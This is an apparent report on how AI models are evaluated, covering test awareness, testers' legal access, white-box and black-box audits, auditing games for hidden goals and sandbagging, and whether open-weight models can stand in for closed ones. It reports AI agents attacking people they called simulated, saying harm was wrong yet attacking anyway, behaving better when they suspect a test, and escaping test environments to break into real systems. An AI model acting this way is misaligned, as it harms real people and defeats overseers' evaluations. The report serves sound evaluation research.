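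In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation without internet access. The software summarizes the model's earlier work during long tasks, and the researchers added statements to this summary suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or stopped it to ask about the maintainer.

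After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This gap between answers and actions weakens a common, easy-to-run kind of safety test, in which a tester describes a situation and asks the model what would be right. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

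The newest Claude model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, did much better, and the researchers had no attacks by it to analyse. However, its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and models that noticed this generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, they also found that more recent Anthropic models showed more awareness of being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from test awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

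Suppose, for example, that an old model suspects a test in 10% of runs and a new one in 70%. Both attack in half of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and in none of the runs in which they do. The old model will then attack in 45% of all runs and the new one in 15%. The attack rate has fallen by two thirds, although the new model is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect a test.

A tester can look for this by comparing only the runs in which the models mention no suspicion. In the example, both models would attack in 50% of those runs. The tester needs the models' full reasoning, which ordinary customers of a closed model usually can't see. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down, which access to its internals might help to detect. The scenarios that arouse no suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways too.

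Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions. That was sensible, but it means the method gave no usable answer about one of the most capable models they had. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar problem among the limitations of the company's own risk assessment, namely that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

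AISI advises testers to count bad behaviour in a simulation, even though a model that thinks the victims are imaginary may see no reason to spare them. If a model attacks whenever it believes that nothing is real, it endangers its users when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined in September, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and it broke into real systems.

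These problems also affect open-weight models, which can recognise tests too. Closed models are harder to check because only the company and the testers it lets in can read the model's reasoning and look for signs that it treated the task as a possible test.

### Legal powers and legal protection

AISI's study of the July incident depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The two agreed terms that let a few researchers from each organisation read the unedited transcripts, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent testing group, for another review. A regulator can't count on the same cooperation from a company that expects an unfavourable result.

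Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, a category that includes GPT, Claude and Gemini. The Commission can do this to check whether a company is obeying the law, if the company's documents are not enough to establish that, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also restrict the model's sale and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

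These powers could solve the access problem for an official investigation, but they give university researchers no right to test models unless the Commission appoints them. The powers may also be weakest before release, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market.

Most independent testers have only the public product and its terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden customers to bypass its safety measures, which testers must attempt to find out how well those measures work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such rules discourage honest safety research, because researchers fear that the company will close their accounts or sue them. They want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith, and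 to protect their accounts from suspension. They consider the companies' own researcher programmes an inadequate substitute because the companies choose who takes part.

US law already offers some protection. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But that policy is about security flaws, so it less clearly covers a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

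A safe harbour would help people test how well a product's safeguards work. AISI's Zero Energy runs could not test this because the safeguards were off. A safe harbour protects testers but does not give them a less restricted model, so it would not let anyone repeat Zero Energy.

Testers would also have to make sure that their own behaviour does not change the result. OpenAI says that Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of hacking prompts from one account may have it classed as high-risk, and then measure a stricter product than most customers use. Registering it with OpenAI as a research account might prevent this, but the company would then know which requests came from a tester. A careful study would compare registered accounts with ordinary ones, so the legal protection would have to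 cover accounts that the company cannot identify in advance.

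## Experiments on what deeper access adds

Legal protection would let more people test closed models, but most testers would still see only the models' answers. Researchers can find out how much this limits testing by giving some testers more access than others to the same model and comparing their findings.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known argument for more access, before most of these experiments took place. It distinguishes several kinds of access. Grey-box access lets an auditor see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to words. White-box access, as the paper defines it, also lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as documents, training data and the company's own test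 results.

### What an auditor can miss

There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which ones matter. Suppose somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular six-letter password. There are about 309 million possible passwords, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have a 0.3% chance of finding the right one. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. That might still not reveal the password, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such searches find weaknesses that other methods would probably miss.

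An auditor who can train the model can also look for abilities the company has suppressed. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

Looking inside a model could also help an auditor show that a problem is absent. Suppose the auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A few hundred conversations without pandering are only weak evidence against this, because the auditor may have picked the wrong topics. The evidence is stronger if the model's activations contain no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal, because the model can't adapt to information it doesn't represent. However, the auditor's method must be good enough to find such a trace, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

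Output-only tests are still informative. Casper and colleagues say that querying a system is useful but insufficient for a rigorous audit, which often has to provide assurance that the system doesn't have some problem. A limited number of prompts can't provide that assurance without further assumptions. The hospital's 1% bound, for example, depended on the assumption that its 300 notes were typical of the rest. This is reasonable for patient notes but not for attackers' prompts, because attackers deliberately look for unusual cases.

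Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. The two positions are compatible, because a dangerous answer is informative however little access the auditor had, while finding no dangerous answers means more if the auditor could also inspect and retrain the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want audits to state how much access the auditors had.

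### Trading access for queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from more access and whether they can compensate for having less. They trained probes, small neural networks that do the auditor's job, on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. Probe size represented the auditor's computing power.

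The audited models compute their answers in a series of layers. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer, and each level after that added the activations from one more layer, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

P(a, n, c) is the best performance that a probe achieves with access a, n queries and computing power c. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same P. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. More of a resource makes no difference where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

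In the lie-detection task, for example, adding one layer improved detection more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no layers reached an average detection score of 0.90, while probes given one layer and only 100 transcripts reached 0.92. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
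|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Average error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Average error falls by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | Average error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated responses | Detection score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if the probe sees more than the answer | Rarely helps, except with the smallest probes |
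| Detecting lies | First visible layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without layers and 0.06 with them | A probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so it makes sense that the number of queries mattered more than access. When a model approves about half of each group, an estimate from 50 applicants per group is typically off by about 0.1, and one from 5,000 per group by about 0.01. Larger probes may have helped partly because of the method, since an auditor can calculate the gap by subtracting one average from the other, without training a neural network.

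In the manipulation task, the company answers a query by secretly running a different one. For example, when an auditor asks about a rejected applicant, a lender might report the model's answer for a similar applicant it had approved. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries, so an auditor couldn't compensate for the lack of access in this task. Adding the layer nearest the input raised the score by 0.05 even when the probes had already seen all the other layers, perhaps because it still held details of the applicant that the later layers had lost.

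An auditor with a copy of the weights wouldn't need a probe for this, because they could rerun the query to check the reported answer. The experiment is closer to a case where the company shares its model's internal numbers with the auditor. If the product is already on sale, an auditor without inside access can also check the answer by sending the same query from an ordinary customer account and comparing the results.

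For the fairness and manipulation tasks, Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers, 1,650 for fairness and 1,500 for manipulation. Each took only five numbers as input. The results help explain why access matters for one task and not another, but the figures are not a reliable guide to how many queries an audit of GPT needs.

The lie-detection task is more realistic, since it used replies from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, with a system prompt telling them either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The benefit of full access varied a lot between models. Probes using only the text scored 0.78 on the Mistral model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively.

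This comparison probably exaggerates what an auditor loses by seeing only text. The text-only probe received a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply, which captures little of their meaning. A lie in this task was a wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly, and a person with a good encyclopedia would have caught many of these lies. The level curves also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which run would score best.

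### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

A real auditor may not know what kind of lie to look for, so Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lies not used in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on the new kinds.

In one new kind of lie, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 with the most data, which is no better than guessing. Access to word probabilities had helped, but adding access to layers made the scores somewhat worse. More transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies whenever the probe had access to layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model instructed to lie, which is little use when a model lies for another reason.

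These results weaken the case for demanding full white-box access just to detect lies, because most of the benefit came from the first layer and the rest sometimes did harm. But some lies are hard to detect any other way. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, one truthfully and one not, and that the difference shows only in their internals.

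### The search for a hidden goal

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and conceal it, then asked four teams of human auditors, who didn't know the goal, to find it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing high marks from a grading system whether or not the work deserves them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues note that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team with only API access failed.

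This is some of the most direct evidence that access matters, but only one team worked without access, and it might have failed even with it. The result also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search tool for its training data were both key to winning. Someone who had downloaded the weights of an ordinary open-weight model would have only the first. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not hold elsewhere.

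White-box tools did less well in later experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, with ten guesses per attempt. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them examined the model's internals. White-box tools helped with some models but slightly worsened results on those trained most thoroughly not to confess.

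However, these black-box tools needed more than an ordinary chat window. They let the auditor write the beginning of the model's answer, or have the model continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation. A commercial API may not allow any of these. The experiment is therefore a good argument for giving outside testers a less restricted way to send text, which would expose much less of a company's technology than access to activations would.

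Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One of their models gave advice that fitted the user's gender but denied knowing the user's gender. Across three kinds of secret, writing the beginning of the model's answer was among the most effective ways to uncover the secret, while reading the model's internals helped less. Deep access doesn't guarantee success. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors looking for models that hid their abilities judged only one of five correctly before they could train the models, and two of five afterwards.

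In all these games, researchers had planted the behaviour, which may make it easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a model's coding mistake caused by misleading names in the code. AI predictors had to say whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Predictors that could read the model's activations did no better than those that saw only the transcript.

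Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of these behaviours were simple and that companies often use such tools on harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. They add that anyone who can query the model could have found the right answers by running the changed prompts. Customers of a closed model can do this too, so a well-designed experiment on outputs is a serious alternative to examining the model's internals.

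### Three levels of access

Companies could offer outsiders much more than a public API without publishing the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define this precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access to make this clearer. The table adds examples from the paper's longer list of possible kinds of access.

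| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see word probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune the model | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A large increase in ability |
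| AL3 | White-box: full access to activations and freer control over further training | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and controlled searches of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Black-box access can include more than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's full reasoning and to versions with the filters off as black-box, so AISI's tests with safeguards off would still be black-box if the testers had no other access.

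Evaluators also need time. The code of practice treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or find out why a test failed.

Companies worry, with some reason, that deep access will leak their technology, because word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. A company could offer a research API that runs an auditor's analysis on the real model and returns the results without letting anyone copy the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version, which the company would then replace with the real model. Or they could work in a secure room at the company's offices, under confidentiality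 agreements like those in financial auditing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already work on site at nuclear facilities.

An on-site visit doesn't always give deep access, however. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, which three researchers carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

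### What a private inspection can settle

AL2 would solve the information restriction problem for testers who received it, because they could see the probabilities behind the answers. Testers who could also examine the filters and other components separately could work out which part of a product produced a result. Controlled searches of the training data would let them check for contamination, which they couldn't do with downloaded weights alone. At AL3, a tester might therefore learn more about a closed model than most researchers can about an open-weight one.

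Deeper access doesn't by itself stop a model from changing, so even a white-box inspection covers only the version inspected. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose confidential audits with deep access to AI companies, and expect some findings to become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A hospital would then know that its evidence was out of date, but a scientist still couldn't rerun an old study. For that, Charnock and colleagues stress the need for continued access to a model after newer ones have replaced it.

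Most readers would also not see the auditors' full report. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, it would go to company boards and sometimes regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Readers who doubted the summary would have to judge whether the auditors were competent, and find out who had paid them and what the company had let them see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make this easier, but they say the best current practice reaches only the lowest. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

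Goyal and colleagues contrast using a few evaluators inside companies, who see a great deal, with using many outsiders, who see less but are more independent. Their experiments suggest that the choice should depend on the question. Many independent teams could measure a fairness gap through an API if they could afford enough queries, and readers could compare their results. Checking whether a company has substituted its answers may require inside access, in which case a second team with the same access could usefully verify the first team's findings.

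A research API with published terms would be more useful to scientists than a confidential audit, because another laboratory could apply to repeat an experiment. The company would still control who got access and how long the model remained available, as OpenAI did when it kept Codex running for researchers.

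## Whether open-weight models can stand in for closed ones

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can examine it, retrain it and keep it without the developer's help. This is largely why Michaelov and colleagues tell researchers to use one if they can. Researchers lose little by following that advice if the open model gives the same answer as a closed one would, but they lose a lot if it doesn't. The risk of a different answer depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

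### How large the gap is

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured the gap with the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first closed model to score at least as high and counted the days since that model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

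When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will until someone releases a better open-weight model. A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, 14 points below Kimi, but it was 177 days behind because Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

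The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

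Epoch AI made that estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights were released in November, so the gap between the two was about five months.

Other estimates of the lag vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on its general index for early 2026, but seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind.

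Some of this variation may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but the private benchmarks may also test skills that open models are weaker at.

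All these gaps are small compared with the one between open and closed models in 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks from that period into a score out of 100, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7 and the open-weight Llama-2-70B got 39.9.

### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Two models with the same score can still behave differently. If each gets 80 of 100 questions right, they may fail on the same 20 questions or on 20 different ones. In the second case, one model is right and the other wrong on 40 questions, and a researcher who used one model's failures to predict the other's would not predict any of them correctly.

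An index that averages many tests can hide even larger differences. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index and GPT-6 Astra 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Although these scores make Kimi look like a good substitute for Astra, AISI says that Kimi did not complete its hardest simulated network. That network may be Zero Energy, which Astra took over in every completed run, though AISI may have corrected the setup mistake before it tested Kimi.

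Differences in safety training can matter more than differences in ability. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. Yet it refused none of the risky tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Using GLM-5.2 to estimate how often Claude Fable 5 refuses biology questions would give a badly wrong answer, because Anthropic's filters caused many of Fable 5's refusals.

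### What researchers do with the weights

Open-weight models also allow experiments that are impossible on closed ones. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models. They found 258 papers that needed access to the weights and, for comparison, 137 papers that used closed models.

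The table shows what the 258 papers did. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several things.

| Use of the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning it for a task | 67% | Partly |
| Examining its internals | 27% | Partly |
| Compressing it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modifying it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continuing its general training | 8% | No |
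| Combining it with other models | 8% | No |
| Testing how it runs on particular hardware | 1% | No |

Prompting isn't in the table because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted open models. Prompting was almost all that researchers did with closed models. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 used it. Finding the other eight papers, which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through the API, required a separate search.

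Closed models allow fine-tuning only within limits. In June 2025, OpenAI's API let customers upload at most 512 megabytes of training data and adjust a few settings, but they couldn't see what the training changed inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit from one gigabyte during Miller and colleagues' review.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. A team in Singapore studied how models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They identified several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for safety and edited those layers. The edited models resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on harmless prompts. With a closed model, the team could have counted successful jailbreaks but could not have located or changed the layers.

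Other questions are about engineering. To find out whether a model can run on a phone, researchers have to install it on one. In 2022, a university team used GPT-2 to demonstrate a way of processing long texts with less memory and computing. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample later used the method.

The review can't show what share of all research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues selected the 258 papers for needing them. But it does show that open models can replace closed ones more easily than the reverse. A team that sends prompts to GPT-4 could send the same prompts to an open model, while a team that edits Llama 2's layers can't edit GPT-4's. The experiments in most of the 137 closed-model papers could therefore have been run on open models, but the results might have been different.

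### When a finding carries over

Some papers tested both kinds of model and got the same result. Miller and colleagues describe one on the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns that A is B often can't work out that B is A. For example, it may learn that a certain woman directed a film but be unable to say who directed it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a closed model, and Llama 1, an open-weight one, on invented facts of this kind, and both failed when asked in the reverse direction.

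Another team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to study how further training can undo safety training. A handful of harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse less often, which agrees with the studies that Casper and colleagues cite. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its safeguards.

The health trial by Bean and colleagues is similar. It tested two models with downloadable weights, Llama 3 and Command R+, and one closed model, GPT-4o. Many of the mistakes seemed to start with the users, which may explain why the problem affected both kinds of model.

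A gap between open-weight and closed models is more likely to appear on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. But on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model even when it came out.

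GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. It also regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. But the results suggest that an open model that matches a closed one on a short test may not match it on a day's work.

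Epoch AI found a similar difference when it tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do, such as drafting short research articles and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the test is too small to show how large the difference is.

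Judging from these cases, a finding seems most likely to carry over if it depends on something both kinds of model share, such as how they learn from text or how people talk to them. It seems least likely to carry over if the task is at the limit of what models can do, or if the developer's decisions determine the result, as with refusals.

### General claims, the limits of ability and named products

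Open models are best suited to testing claims about language models in general. For example, the claim that language models can't reverse what they learn is better tested on several open models than on GPT, because other researchers can repeat the work and look for the cause. This fits Ivanova's preference for open models in basic science. But a result from Llama alone may reflect one of Meta's decisions, so a general claim needs to be tested on models from several developers, with different sizes and training data.

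Open models can only partly settle what AI can do at its best. If Kimi K3.1 Pro completes a task, then AI can do that task, and anyone with enough hardware can check. If Kimi fails, a closed model may still succeed, so an open model's failure in December is weak evidence about the best closed models that month. Even a three-month lag between open and closed models can matter to someone preparing for cyberattacks. It matters less in a paper that spends nine months in peer review, because an open model may well have caught up with the closed one by the time the paper is published.

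Open-weight models are least useful for claims about a named product. Even if Kimi and GPT have the same benchmark scores, testing Kimi won't show how often a note-summarising product built on GPT omits medication doses. If the vendor had built the product on an open-weight model, a hospital could download the same weights, but it would still need to test the complete product.

Researchers can sometimes use an open model to form a hypothesis and then test it on a closed one. Suppose a team finds that an open model drops doses because it gives too little weight to the middle of long notes. If GPT has the same weakness, it should drop more doses from the middle of a note than from the beginning. The team can test this through the API with a few hundred notes. A positive result wouldn't prove that the cause is the same, because GPT's internals are hidden, but it would be better evidence about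 GPT than results from the open model alone.

### The costs of using open models

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.5 terabytes and require 19 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university departments have that much hardware to spare for one experiment.

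Most of the open models in the CSET review had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which one graphics chip or a small cluster can handle. These smaller models are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. For a researcher with one good computer, the gap may therefore be closer to a year than to Raschka's three months.

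Renting an open model from a host is much cheaper than buying hardware. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Higton and colleagues found that hosted open-weight models can give unstable answers, so Michaelov and colleagues seem too optimistic when they say that such hosting services resolve the versioning problem. A researcher can use a host for cheap early tests and then run the final experiment on a copy with known settings.

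Running a model locally also takes skill, which may put off doctors or psychologists who could start using ChatGPT in minutes. Free software has made running models locally easier. With the transformers package, for example, the same code can generate text, calculate probabilities and inspect the internals of many models.

More money or skill won't help researchers find out what a developer trained its model on. None of the eight model families in the CSET review came with public pretraining data, so their users face much the same contamination problem as users of GPT. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM have public data, and their developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With both, researchers can see when an ability appeared and what data the model had been trained on by then. But researchers who need the training data have far fewer models to choose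 from and may have to accept a weaker one.

Michaelov and colleagues note that researchers who avoid closed models also learn less about products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which hundreds of millions of people use.

Shared facilities reduce the hardware problem. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which the National Science Foundation supports, and its European counterpart, eDIF, give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. The NNsight tool helps them alter those states and see how the answers change. A linguist without a graphics chip could use one of these facilities to test whether a particular layer affects a model's grammar.

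This is similar to the research API that Casper and colleagues want companies to offer for closed models. However, the facility doesn't control the only copy of a model, so researchers can continue their work elsewhere if the facility stops hosting it.
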